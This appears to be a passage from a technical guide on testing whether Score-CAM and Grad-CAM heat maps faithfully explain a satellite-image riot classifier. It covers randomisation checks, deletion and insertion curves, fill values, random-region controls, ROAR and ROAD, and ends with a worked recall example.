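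The pass may not extend to every version of Score-CAM either. Randomizing only the last layer of ResNet18 leaves the activation maps unchanged, because they come from before that layer. Only the 512 channel weights in Score-CAM's sum can change. If the layer's random weights are small, every masked tile gets a riot probability near 0.5, and a softmax over channels gives each activation map a weight of about 1/512. If the program also fed probabilities into that softmax for the trained network, the channel weights were already nearly equal before randomization. The two heat maps are then almost the same, however well the network was trained.

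A numerical version of the test takes little computation for a riot classifier. It should compare the 49 values of the original 7 by 7 grid, because enlarging the map adds no information. Rank correlations between two unrelated sets of 49 values vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the tester needs to average over many tiles.

### Why a larger change is not a better result

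Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* against ranking heat-map methods by how much their maps change when the model is randomised, as some researchers have done. Two maps of independent noise have almost no structure in common, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score. Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat several gradient methods when Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted patches and measured the fall in the class score.

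They also show that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers become random. Take a neuron with random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. It receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and each large activation is at least $K$ times as large as any small one. The probability that the large ones make a positive contribution and the small ones together exceed it is at most

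$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With equal numbers and $K = 5$, this is about 6 per cent. A stadium roof that produces strong activations in the trained lower layers will therefore probably remain important to a classifier with random upper layers, so a heat map that still highlights the roof may be correct.

Skip connections, which all ResNets use, have a similar effect because they carry activations unchanged around a group of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the heat maps barely changed, but the network's behaviour had barely changed either, as the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects the map, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

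The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified form of the test on these images, probably because a trained network has to respond more to one of the two objects, whereas in an ordinary picture trained and random networks both respond to the only object there. The result may also depend on how the random weights are drawn. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that it varies with the randomisation technique, although Adebayo and colleagues got identical results from two different distributions.

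Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages the heat maps over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This took away only a little of the advantage that noisy methods have: on VGG16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. The second repair randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

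$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map from the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels whose value falls into bin $i$ of a histogram. A positive $q$ counts as a pass. This test avoids SSIM, but a histogram ignores position, so $q$ would be zero if randomisation moved a bright patch from a market to a river without changing its shape.

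Klotz and colleagues used the second repair on three satellite datasets. Grad-CAM scored 0.46 to 0.67, above random maps on all three. LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the network's outputs, scored no better than random maps on any of them. LIME's importance values come entirely from those outputs, so a low score does not prove that a map is independent of the network. Klotz and colleagues did not test Score-CAM, which also runs the network on partly hidden images.

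Adebayo and colleagues designed a companion test that scrambles the labels instead. They trained one network on the correct labels and another on shuffled ones, until the second had memorised the labels of more than 95 per cent of its training images. Grad-CAM's maps for the second network were different and more disconnected. For a riot classifier, this would test whether the map depends on any relation between the images and the riots, but it requires training a second network. A map that passes either test depends on the network, but even a map that depends on every weight can highlight the wrong part of the tile.

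### Switching the class

A heat map that explains a label should usually change when the user asks about another label. To test this, the tester computes maps for two classes on the same tile, and clearly different maps count as a pass. Wang and colleagues also used such pairs to find the cause of errors. Their network classified one photograph labelled "bicycle" as "person". By comparing the maps for the two classes, they traced the mistake to the rider, since people appear in most of the bicycle photographs used for training.

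Published examples conflict on how well Score-CAM separates classes. In *FD-CAM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) found it worse than Grad-CAM on a photograph that VGG16 scored 97.12 per cent for "dog" and 0.68 per cent for "cat". They reason that masking the image may change a very low class score only slightly, so the channel weights for that class carry little information. But Wang and colleagues printed a clear map for "tiger cat", which scored only 0.2 per cent. The difference may come from whether the weights pass through a softmax over channels, which turns tiny differences in probability into nearly equal weights. Without that softmax, only the ratios between the weights matter, because the program rescales the finished map, and these ratios can be large even when all the scores are small.

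The method itself makes heat maps for different classes somewhat similar. The activation maps do not depend on the class, so the heat maps for any two classes are sums of the same 512 grids and differ only in their channel weights. If a few filters respond very strongly to a city centre, any set of positive weights tends to make the centre bright. Li and colleagues also found that many channels in a layer are near-duplicates, and moving weight from one duplicate to another leaves the heat map almost unchanged.

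In a two-class network the non-riot probability is 1 minus the riot probability. Let $p_k$ be the riot probability of the tile masked by map $k$ and $p_b$ that of the baseline image. The channel weight for non-riot is then

$$(1 - p_k) - (1 - p_b) = -(p_k - p_b)$$

which is the riot weight with the opposite sign. Before ReLU, the non-riot map is an exact negative of the riot map. After ReLU, the two maps cannot overlap anywhere, even if the network's weights are random. The earlier example of a market, a junction and a bare field shows how the other versions behave:

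| Source of the channel weights | Riot map at market, junction, field | Non-riot map at market, junction, field |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, softmax over channels | 1.00, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.18, 1.00 |
| Class probabilities, softmax over channels | 0.42, 0.60, 1.00 | 0.09, 0.27, 1.00 |
| Class probabilities, divided by their sum | 0.79, 1.00, 0.83 | 0.01, 0.20, 1.00 |
| Rise in class probability over the baseline | 1.00, 0.44, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

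When a softmax over channels turns the probabilities into weights, the field is brightest in the heat maps for both classes, although every row uses the same network. On a two-class network, comparing the two classes' heat maps therefore mostly tests how the weights are computed.

Using logits does not solve the problem, because the predicted label depends only on the difference between the two logits. If dense housing raised both by the same amount, it could be bright in both maps without influencing the label. Using the difference between the logits as the class score would remove this effect, but the changes in the two classes' scores would again be equal and opposite. A riot classifier makes only one decision, so the second map adds little.

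The test is more informative when the network has many classes, but similar maps don't always indicate a fault. Klotz and colleagues point out that two classes may both depend on a third that is present in the tile. Harbours and beaches, for instance, might both depend on the sea, so similar maps for them would be correct. Noise is also a problem, because random maps can differ more than real ones. On a scale where higher values mean less similar maps, random maps averaged 0.97 in their experiments, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.71 and 0.83.

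### A network that cannot use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network whose output doesn't depend on the bottom of the image, so part of the correct heat map is known. They modified VGG16 so that its last activation maps had 14 by 14 cells. In the next layer, they set every weight connected to the bottom nine rows of cells to zero and kept those weights at zero while training the network on ImageNet. The top five rows still respond to some pixels below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the area, have no influence on the output. The network classified 66.5 per cent of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the zeroed weights.

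They then made two sets of 100 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind region. One set joined pieces of two ImageNet photographs, and an image generator produced the other. For each heat map $L$, they measured the activity in the blind region as

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert L_{\text{blind}} \rVert_2}{\lVert L \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. A map that respects the block has $\mu = 0$.

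Score-CAM averaged 19.9 per cent on the joined photographs and 18.5 per cent on the generated images, while Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 and 21.6 per cent. Score-CAM's lead is small compared with the spread between images, which was 10 points or more for both methods. Of the eight methods compared, only HiResCAM, which multiplies the gradient and the activation cell by cell, scored zero, but it left too much of the image blank, the bottom 61 per cent.

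These percentages are not shares of the heat map's brightness. A uniform map would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49 per cent. Score-CAM's activity in the blind region was about two fifths of that level, which is far from negligible for an area that cannot affect the answer.

The error occurs because Score-CAM gives each activation map a single weight. If a filter responds to both animals, the upper animal raises the map's weight, which also brightens the lower animal in the heat map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues define Score-CAM with a softmax over channels, which makes every weight positive. Any cell in the blind region where a filter fires must therefore have a heat map value above zero.

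The error would probably be a different size in a riot classifier based on ResNet18. The altered VGG16 treats the upper and lower cells of its last activation maps differently, whereas ResNet18 averages each map over all its cells, so it uses every cell and a filter has the same effect on the logit wherever it fires. The problem can return when a user picks an earlier layer to get a finer grid, because the later layers can treat positions differently.

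Repeating the experiment on ResNet18 would also need a different design. Each cell of its last layer can respond to an area 435 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel tile, so every part of the image would still influence the output after the bottom rows of that layer were blocked. Even a map that stayed dark in a region with no influence could rank the other regions wrongly.

### Overlap with known objects

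Wang and colleagues also compared Score-CAM with boxes that annotators had drawn around objects. Their energy-based pointing game measures the share of the heat map's total value that lies inside the box $B$:

$$\text{Proportion} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}}$$

"Score-CAM: Score-Weighted Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks" tested localisation on 500 images drawn at random from the ImageNet validation set, using only images with a single box for the class and an object covering no more than half of the image. Score-CAM put 63.7 per cent of the heat map's total value inside the box, compared with 48.1 per cent for Grad-CAM and 49.3 per cent for Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently at each position. A uniform map would score the share of the image that the box covers, which here was at most 50 per cent. These results are good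 evidence that Score-CAM locates objects, but only indirect evidence that the network used the highlighted pixels.

Excluding large objects matters for satellite images. If the class covers a share $a$ of the tile, a uniform heat map scores $a$. When a forest or field fills the tile, every heat map scores 100 per cent, so this measure fails in the same way as the share of the brightest pixels inside the outline.

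Scores can be uninformative even when several classes share a tile. When Klotz and colleagues applied the brightest-pixels measure to two of their datasets, Grad-CAM scored 0.50 and 0.48, while random maps scored 0.47 and 0.45. The gap was wider on the third dataset, at 0.74 against 0.59. Overlap measures were the least reliable of those they examined. Reporting a uniform map's score next to each result would at least show how much higher a heat map could score. Riots have no outline to compare a heat map with, so the test can't be used for them.

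### Good maps from a poor classifier

Wang and colleagues say that Score-CAM can localise objects well even when the network classifies badly. They show two heat maps for one image, one from a VGG16 with 22.0 per cent accuracy that they had not fine-tuned (trained further for the task), and one from a fine-tuned VGG16 with 90.1 per cent accuracy. The second map is more focused, but both highlight the object. They suggest using the noise in the map as a sign of how well the network classifies.

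Their remark is hard to reconcile with using localisation as evidence of faithfulness. If a network that is usually wrong produces a map centred on the object, the map may partly show where the filters activate, regardless of what the network predicts. Strong activations can make up for poor weights, as they did for the bare field in the earlier example. One pair of pictures does not prove this, since the weaker network may have classified that image correctly.

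Correlating the Score-CAM map with an equally weighted average of the 512 activation maps would show how much the Score-CAM weights contribute. The program already has the activation maps, so the comparison is simple. If the two results are nearly identical across many riot tiles, the extra forward passes used to compute the weights have added almost nothing. The highlighted places might still matter to the classifier, because strong activations often affect the output, but testing this requires changing those places in the tile.

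## Designing a region-removal test

A removal test overwrites the places that a heat map highlights, runs the same network on the altered tile and measures how much the output worsens. Warnke and Runfola tested their riot classifier this way. A large decline suggests that the network relied on the highlighted places, although the damage to the image may have caused part of the decline. A small decline is ambiguous too, because the network may have used the same evidence elsewhere in the tile.

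### The procedure

The tester needs a trained network, tiles from outside its training set and a heat map for each tile. The test then has five steps:

1. Record the network's output for every unaltered tile.
2. Select the highlighted pixels of each tile, by a threshold or by area.
3. Overwrite them with a fill value and run the network again.
4. Return to the unaltered tile, overwrite randomly placed regions of the same area and shape, and run the network again. Repeat this with several placements.
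5. Compare the loss from step 3 with the average loss from step 4.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The tester should choose the threshold, the fill value and the measure of loss before seeing any results, since each can change the conclusion.

### How much of the tile to remove

A heat-map threshold of 0.8 selects a much larger area on some tiles than on others. On a 7 by 7 grid with a single bright cell, the patch above 0.8 covers about 0.2 per cent of the tile, whereas an evenly bright map can exceed 0.8 almost everywhere. The tile with the evenly bright map will probably lose more of its class score simply because it loses more pixels.

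The alternative is to remove a fixed area, for instance the brightest 20 per cent of every tile. If the bright part is smaller than that, the rule also removes ground that the map left dark. Many dark pixels have a value of exactly zero after ReLU, so the program has to choose among tied pixels. In *endoExplain*, a study of heat maps for colonoscopy images, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) found ties at the cutoff in 1,233 of 6,000 maps. They broke the ties with a fixed shuffle of the pixel positions, which scatters part of the removed area over the image.

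Removing every pixel above a heat-map threshold can test whether the patches a reader sees as bright matter to the model, as long as the control removes an equal area from the same tile. Removing a fixed area is fairer for comparing heat-map methods, because otherwise a method could do better just by highlighting more.

Both rules produce a single cut. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed measuring a whole curve. Their deletion test removes pixels from the brightest to the dimmest and records the class score along the way. If $s(q)$ is the score after the brightest share $q$ of the pixels has gone, the result is the area under the curve (AUC):

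$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 s(q)\,dq$$

A steep early fall in the score gives a small area under the curve, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Wang and colleagues used steps of 1 per cent, which takes about 100 forward passes per tile. That is roughly 650,000 passes for 6,490 tiles, a fifth of the number Score-CAM needs to compute the heat maps.

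The area under the curve gives every stage equal weight, including the late ones, where the network receives little except the fill value. Two maps can have equal areas under the curve and still differ over the first 10 per cent of pixels removed, which are the ones that stand out in a published figure. It therefore helps to report the score after a few small removals, such as 5, 10 and 20 per cent of pixels, alongside the total area.

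### Removing and keeping

The tester can also remove pixels in the opposite order, starting with the least relevant. Removing the least relevant 80 per cent leaves only the most relevant 20 per cent, so this is a keep-only test. If both tests use the same fill value, the resulting curve is the insertion curve in reverse.

A removal test checks whether the highlighted region is necessary for the model's prediction, and a keep-only test checks whether it is sufficient. A correct heat map can fail the removal test and pass the keep-only test, as in the earlier example of the two stadiums.

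*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one that the network would not normally receive. It also reports that insertion favours spread-out maps. This may benefit class activation maps, since enlarging their coarse grid spreads every patch over a wide area.

Average Drop and Average Increase, two of the most common scores for heat maps, are keep-only measures despite the word "drop". The tester multiplies the image by its heat map, so that dark regions disappear, and runs the network on what remains. Let $Y_i$ be the class score for the full image $i$, $O_i$ the score for the masked image and $N$ the number of images. Then

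$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}$$

$$\text{Average Increase} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,O_i>Y_i\,]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose masking lowers one image's score from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises another's from 0.5 to 0.7. The first has a drop of 25 per cent and the second counts as zero, so Average Drop is 12.5 per cent and Average Increase is 50 per cent. A low Average Drop is good, because it means that the highlighted part was enough to keep the score up. The formula for Average Drop that Wang and colleagues print omits the division by $N$. Taken literally, it would add up the percentages of all 2,000 images in their experiment, but the figures they report are clearly averages.

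Both measures have a serious weakness. They give an excellent score to a map that highlights nearly everything, because such a map barely changes the image. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, demonstrated this with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM, whose map is 1 everywhere except for the top left pixel, which is 0. On VGG16 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15 per cent and an Average Increase of 45.51 per cent, better than every real method they tested. The Average Increase is so high because it counts every rise, however small. Blacking out one corner pixel shifts VGG16's score slightly, and on nearly half of the images it shifted upwards. Fake-CAM did much worse than the real methods on the deletion test, with an area under the curve of 32.87 per cent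 against their 8.82 to 11.59 per cent.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, Average DCC, which is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

All three measures are on a scale from 0 to 1 here. Coherency measures how similar the heat map stays when the method runs again on the masked image, and Complexity measures how much of the image the map highlights. Fake-CAM has a Complexity of almost 1, so the middle fraction becomes very large and the combined score falls to nearly zero. But like other measures that reward compact maps, the combined score would also penalise a correct map of a forest tile. It also doesn't exclude all useless maps. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports naive maps that score well on both Complexity and Average Drop.

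A simpler remedy is to keep an equal area of the image for every map, so that highlighting more brings no advantage. Wang and colleagues did something similar by blanking out half of the pixels in each image.

### The fill value

Removed pixels still need a value and, as with Score-CAM's masks, no value is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the fill can create false evidence. For example, if the tester reveals an oval region on a plain grey canvas, the network may classify the image as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start their insertion test from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings and the colours that remain.

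Klotz and colleagues show that filling a removed region with a constant colour can give misleading scores on a satellite image. Their network gave a tile a score of 0.90 for farmland. When they covered part of the field with a black rectangle, the score rose to 0.99. They attribute the rise to the rectangle rather than to the covered crops having counted against farmland. The rectangle made the tile unlike anything in the training data, and a network's output is unreliable on such images. With most of the pixels black, the score was still 0.38.

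Choosing a value to fill the removed region is harder when images have more than three bands. A zero in a thermal band has no physical meaning, and near-infrared bands always record some radiation. Klotz and colleagues recommend using the mean value instead, which at least lies within the range of the network's training data.

Inpainting fills the gap with plausible generated texture, which avoids visible patches but can introduce new evidence. If it replaces a market with dense housing, and housing raises the network's riot score, the score may not fall at all. Repeating the test with two different fill values is an easy safeguard, because a result that reflects the network's use of the region should hold with both.

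### Redundancy

Removing the right pixels can also have little effect because similar pixels remain. Klotz and colleagues took a tile with a large area of farmland and removed pixels, starting with the most relevant according to a Grad-CAM map. The farmland score was 0.98 after they removed 10 per cent of the pixels, 0.64 after 50 per cent and 0.31 after 90 per cent. A tester who stopped at 10 per cent might have concluded that the map was wrong, although the remaining fields contained the same evidence.

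A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose the logit for forest is −1 plus 5 times the share of the forest still visible, and a sigmoid turns the logit into a score. The full tile has a logit of 4 and a score of 0.98. Removing 10 per cent of the forest lowers the score only to 0.97, removing half lowers it to 0.82, and removing 90 per cent lowers it to 0.38. Now suppose that in another tile, a stadium covering 5 per cent of the area contributes all 5 points to the stadium logit. Removing the stadium lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.27. Both heat maps could be faithful, yet a test that removes only a small area would make the forest map look useless.

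Score drops are hard to compare between classes because a class that depends on one compact object will usually show a larger drop than a class that fills the tile, regardless of how good the heat maps are. The riot class could be either kind. If the network responds to a street pattern that runs through a whole district, removing the brightest block may lower the score only slightly.

### How reliable removal metrics are on satellite images

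Klotz and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of such tests on satellite images. They evaluated ten metrics with five heat-map methods, which did not include Score-CAM. The five were Grad-CAM, LIME, Occlusion (which hides patches in turn), LRP and DeepLIFT. LRP and DeepLIFT both pass values backwards through the network, and DeepLIFT works with the difference between the image's score and that of a baseline image.

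Their three datasets cover very different scales:

| Dataset | Pixel width | Tile width | Bands | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 10 m | 1.2 km | 10 | 19 |
| DeepGlobe | 0.5 m | 60 m | 3 | 6 |
| Five Billion Pixels | 4 m | about 1 km | 4 | 24 |

The ten metrics form five pairs, which measure faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the image, overlap with reference outlines, complexity, and sensitivity to a change of weights or class. The two faithfulness metrics are removal tests. Faithfulness Estimate correlates the total brightness of the removed pixels with the fall in the score. The other, IROF, divides the tile into segments and removes them in order of average brightness. Its printed formula is

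$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{\kappa=0}^{K}\frac{f(x_\kappa)}{f(x)}$$

where $x_\kappa$ is the tile without its $\kappa$ brightest segments and $f$ is the class score. This average is low when the score falls quickly. Klotz and colleagues nevertheless treat high IROF values as good, so their results are presumably 1 minus this average.

They had no correct heat map to compare with, so they tested whether each metric behaved consistently when they added noise to the image or to the network's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the predicted label, the metric's scores and its ranking of the methods should stay the same. If the noise changes the label, the scores should get worse. The result is an average over four criteria, and the best possible value is 1.

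The two robustness metrics did best, at 0.79 and 0.68. IROF reached 0.60 and Faithfulness Estimate 0.56, just ahead of the two overlap metrics at 0.52 and 0.51. On BigEarthNet, IROF got 0.01 on one of the four criteria because disruptive noise almost never lowered the IROF score as it should have. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to redundancy.

They then varied IROF's settings on BigEarthNet. Reliability rose to 0.75 when they removed the least relevant segments first and filled them with the mean. Removing the most relevant segments first gave 0.64 with the mean and 0.61 with black, and a fill they call uniform gave 0.58. They recommend filling with the mean and removing the least relevant segments first.

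The order made much more difference than the choice between mean and black. Reversing the order also replaces a test of necessity with a test of sufficiency, so the more reliable setting cannot simply replace the other. Klotz and colleagues also acknowledge that a reliable metric may still fail to measure faithfulness. To find out whether a riot classifier depends on certain places, a tester still has to remove those places, and can add the keep-only version as a second result.

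The comparison also included random heat maps, which scored 0.44, 0.57 and 0.39 on IROF for the three datasets. The best real methods scored 0.59, 0.68 and 0.62. On DeepGlobe, the random maps scored more than four fifths as high as the best method, so an IROF score means little unless the random score is reported with it.

### What to measure

The tester can record the class score, the accuracy over all tiles, or the recall for each class. The class score can change even when the label does not, but a probability near 1 barely falls even when removal has a large effect on the logits. If removal cuts the riot logit's lead over the non-riot logit from 6 points to 3, the riot probability falls by only 0.045. On a tile with a lead of 1 point, the same loss of 3 points lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.12. The difference between the two logits falls by 3 points on both tiles, so it is the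 better quantity to average.

Accuracy and recall are easier to interpret, because they count labels that changed. Reporting recall for both classes reveals a shift from one class to the other that accuracy can conceal. Suppose a network has a recall of 85 per cent on 100 riot tiles and on 100 non-riot tiles. After the removal, riot recall is 65 per cent and non-riot recall is 95 per cent. Accuracy has fallen by only 5 points, from 85 to 80 per cent, although riot recall has fallen by 20. The rise in non-riot recall may mean that the fill value pushes every tile towards the non-riot label, whatever the removed region contained.

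If the tester includes only tiles that the network classified correctly, recall starts at 100 per cent and can only fall, so any damage to the image looks like evidence that the heat map is right. Selecting tiles with high scores has a similar but milder effect.

### Random regions as a control

Almost any damage to an image can lower the model's output, so a drop is informative only when compared with the drop from removing something else. Two studies from 2026, one on medical images and one on plants, show how much this comparison can change the conclusion, though neither tested Score-CAM.

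Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco trained a network to recognise polyps (growths on the lining of the bowel). They replaced the top 20 per cent of pixels with the mean colour and measured the fall in the polyp logit. As a control, they removed an equal area at random, 20 times per image. They ran the test on 1,000 images of polyps and separately analysed the 172 with a score of at least 0.90.

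| Pixels removed | Fall in logit, 172 high-scoring images | Fall in logit, all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.80 | −0.36 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.67 | −0.37 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.52 | −0.60 |
| HiResCAM | 1.66 | 0.32 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.69 | −0.19 |
| Random | 1.91 | 0.56 |

On the high-scoring images, all five methods produced a clear fall in the logit, but random removal, the control in the last row, produced a larger one. Without that control, each method would have seemed to pass. The 95 per cent intervals for HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM overlap with the control's, while the falls for the other three methods are well below it. Over all 1,000 images, removing the pixels chosen by four of the methods raised the logit on average.

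The network's training set was also unusual. Only 19 of its 721 polyp images showed ordinary polyps, the kind in all 1,000 test images. The rest showed polyps that doctors had stained with dye and lifted. The network may have relied on something other than the polyps, so the result is stronger evidence of the need for a control than of how these heat-map methods perform in general.

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, classified photographs of healthy and diseased vegetable plants and ran the deletion test on 200 of them. The area under the curve was 0.356 for Grad-CAM, 0.340 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.225 for removing pixels in random order. Lower values are better in this test because they mean the model's score fell faster, so random order did better than both methods. The insertion test, where higher values are better, reversed the ranking, with 0.932 for Grad-CAM, 0.925 for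 Grad-CAM++ and 0.902 for random order.

Mandal and colleagues attribute the deletion result to redundancy. The leaf fills most of the picture and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing a compact region leaves plenty of evidence. This is plausible and would also apply to a field or a uniform suburb. However, they computed the random control on only 50 images, and the area it removed differed from the maps' in shape as well as position. Random order scatters the removed pixels over the whole leaf, which disturbs the texture everywhere, somewhat as noise does. Noise cut their network's accuracy from 99.57 to 67.33 per cent at the third of five noise levels and to 20.16 per cent at the fifth. Petsiuk and colleagues similarly warn that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, meaning that slight changes in pixel values cause large changes in the score.

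A fair control should therefore match the shape of the highlighted region. The endoExplain control matched the area, but its description doesn't mention matching the shape. Two easy ways to match both are to move the same mask to a random position on the tile, or to use the mask from a different tile, cut to the same area. The second also preserves any tendency of the maps to highlight the centre, so it separates information specific to the tile from a general tendency of Score-CAM. Either way, the control region will sometimes overlap the highlighted one, which makes the control slightly too strict. With 20 per cent of the tile removed, the overlap averages about a fifth of the region if all positions are equally likely.

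*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used both random pixels and an edge detector as controls. On city tiles, an edge detector would mostly pick out buildings and roads. If removing these lowers the riot classifier's performance as much as removing the highlighted places, the heat map may show little more than the built-up area.

### Distribution shift, retraining and better infilling

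A deeper objection to every removal test is that a network's performance is predictable only on images like those it was trained on, and a tile with a hole in it is unlike them. The output may worsen because useful information has gone or because the tile differs from the training images. Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network could not use it.

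In their solution, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), the tester computes a heat map for every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the mean, and trains a new network from scratch at each level. The better the heat map, the more this removal lowers the new network's accuracy. By this standard, the ordinary gradient-based methods that Hooker and colleagues tried did no better than a random ranking, but they did not test class activation maps.

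Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and averaged five training runs for each variant. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) restricts its ROAR experiment to CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, to limit computation. A riot classifier needs less. Five removal levels with five runs each require 25 training runs for the heat maps and another 25 for the random control, which is manageable for a ResNet18 and thousands of tiles.

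More fundamentally, ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the heat maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information.

Their own demonstration with artificial data shows what changes when the network is a new one. Each example has 16 values, collected in a vector $x$, and a label $y$:

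$$x = \frac{a\,z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four of the 16 values carry the signal $z$, while the noise $\eta$ affects all of them. Hooker and colleagues first removed the twelve values without signal. The accuracy of a linear model soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative values. They conclude that testing without retraining made useless values appear important.

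The original model did use those twelve values, though. The signal is much weaker than the noise $\eta$, and a least-squares model can estimate $\eta$ from them and subtract it from the first four values. Without the twelve values the subtraction fails, so the fall in accuracy correctly shows that the original model depended on them. The retrained model found another way to cancel the noise. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data. Someone who wants to know what an existing riot classifier uses has to test the original network, despite the distribution shift.

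Retraining also creates a new problem. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, point out that the shape of the hole can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A correct heat map highlights the object, and removing it leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can read the answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

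$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

$x'$ is the altered image, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask (the shape and position of the hole). The left side limits how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask itself. The third is the class information the mask would add if the altered image were already known. If the fill value makes the hole plainly visible, the mask adds nothing, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask distorts the result.

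Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the hole harder to see by interpolating the removed pixels from their neighbours and adding a little noise. With this filling, the results for the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first orders agree better. They also found that retraining then makes no significant difference, so ROAD omits it, which reduces computation by up to 99 per cent.

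ROAD suits satellite tiles because it keeps the original network and avoids black patches. It probably works less well for large compact regions than for scattered pixels, because interpolating across a gap of 100 metres or more produces a smooth surface that may look like water or bare ground. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD also favour blurry maps. The CIFAR-10 experiment supports this, since smoothing a sharper map improved its ROAR result to the level of Grad-CAM's. Any class activation map enlarged from a 7 by 7 grid would have this advantage over a map with finer detail.

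For a riot classifier, the most useful basic design keeps the original network, covers the removed region with a mean or interpolated fill, and compares the result with removing random regions of the same size and shape. This comparison removes much of the effect of distribution shift, because both altered tiles contain a similar hole, but it can't remove all of it. A grey patch stands out more among bright roofs than on a bare field, so the same hole may affect the output more in one place than in the other, even if the network relies on neither area.

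### A worked example

Suppose a network correctly labels 180 of 200 riot tiles, a recall of 90 per cent. The tester removes the 10 per cent of each tile where the heat map is brightest and, for comparison, separately removes a random region of the same area and shape. The tester does both removals first with a black fill and then with the mean colour.

| Fill value | Recall without highlighted regions | Recall without random regions | Loss, highlighted | Loss, random | Difference |
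|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 57% | 30 points | 33 points | −3 points |
| Mean colour | 72% | 84% | 18 points | 6 points | 12 points |

The network loses 30 points when the highlighted region is filled with black, but it loses even more when random patches are filled with black, so this loss is no evidence for the heat map. Filling the region with the mean colour gives a loss of 18 points, which is 12 more than the loss from random patches filled with the same colour.

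The tester can also estimate how far chance might explain the 12 points. Assume one random region per tile and the mean colour as the fill. On 32 tiles the network is right without the random region and wrong without the highlighted one, and on 8 tiles the reverse is true. The difference is $(32-8)/200$, or 12 points, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{32+8-\frac{(32-8)^2}{200}} \approx 0.030$$

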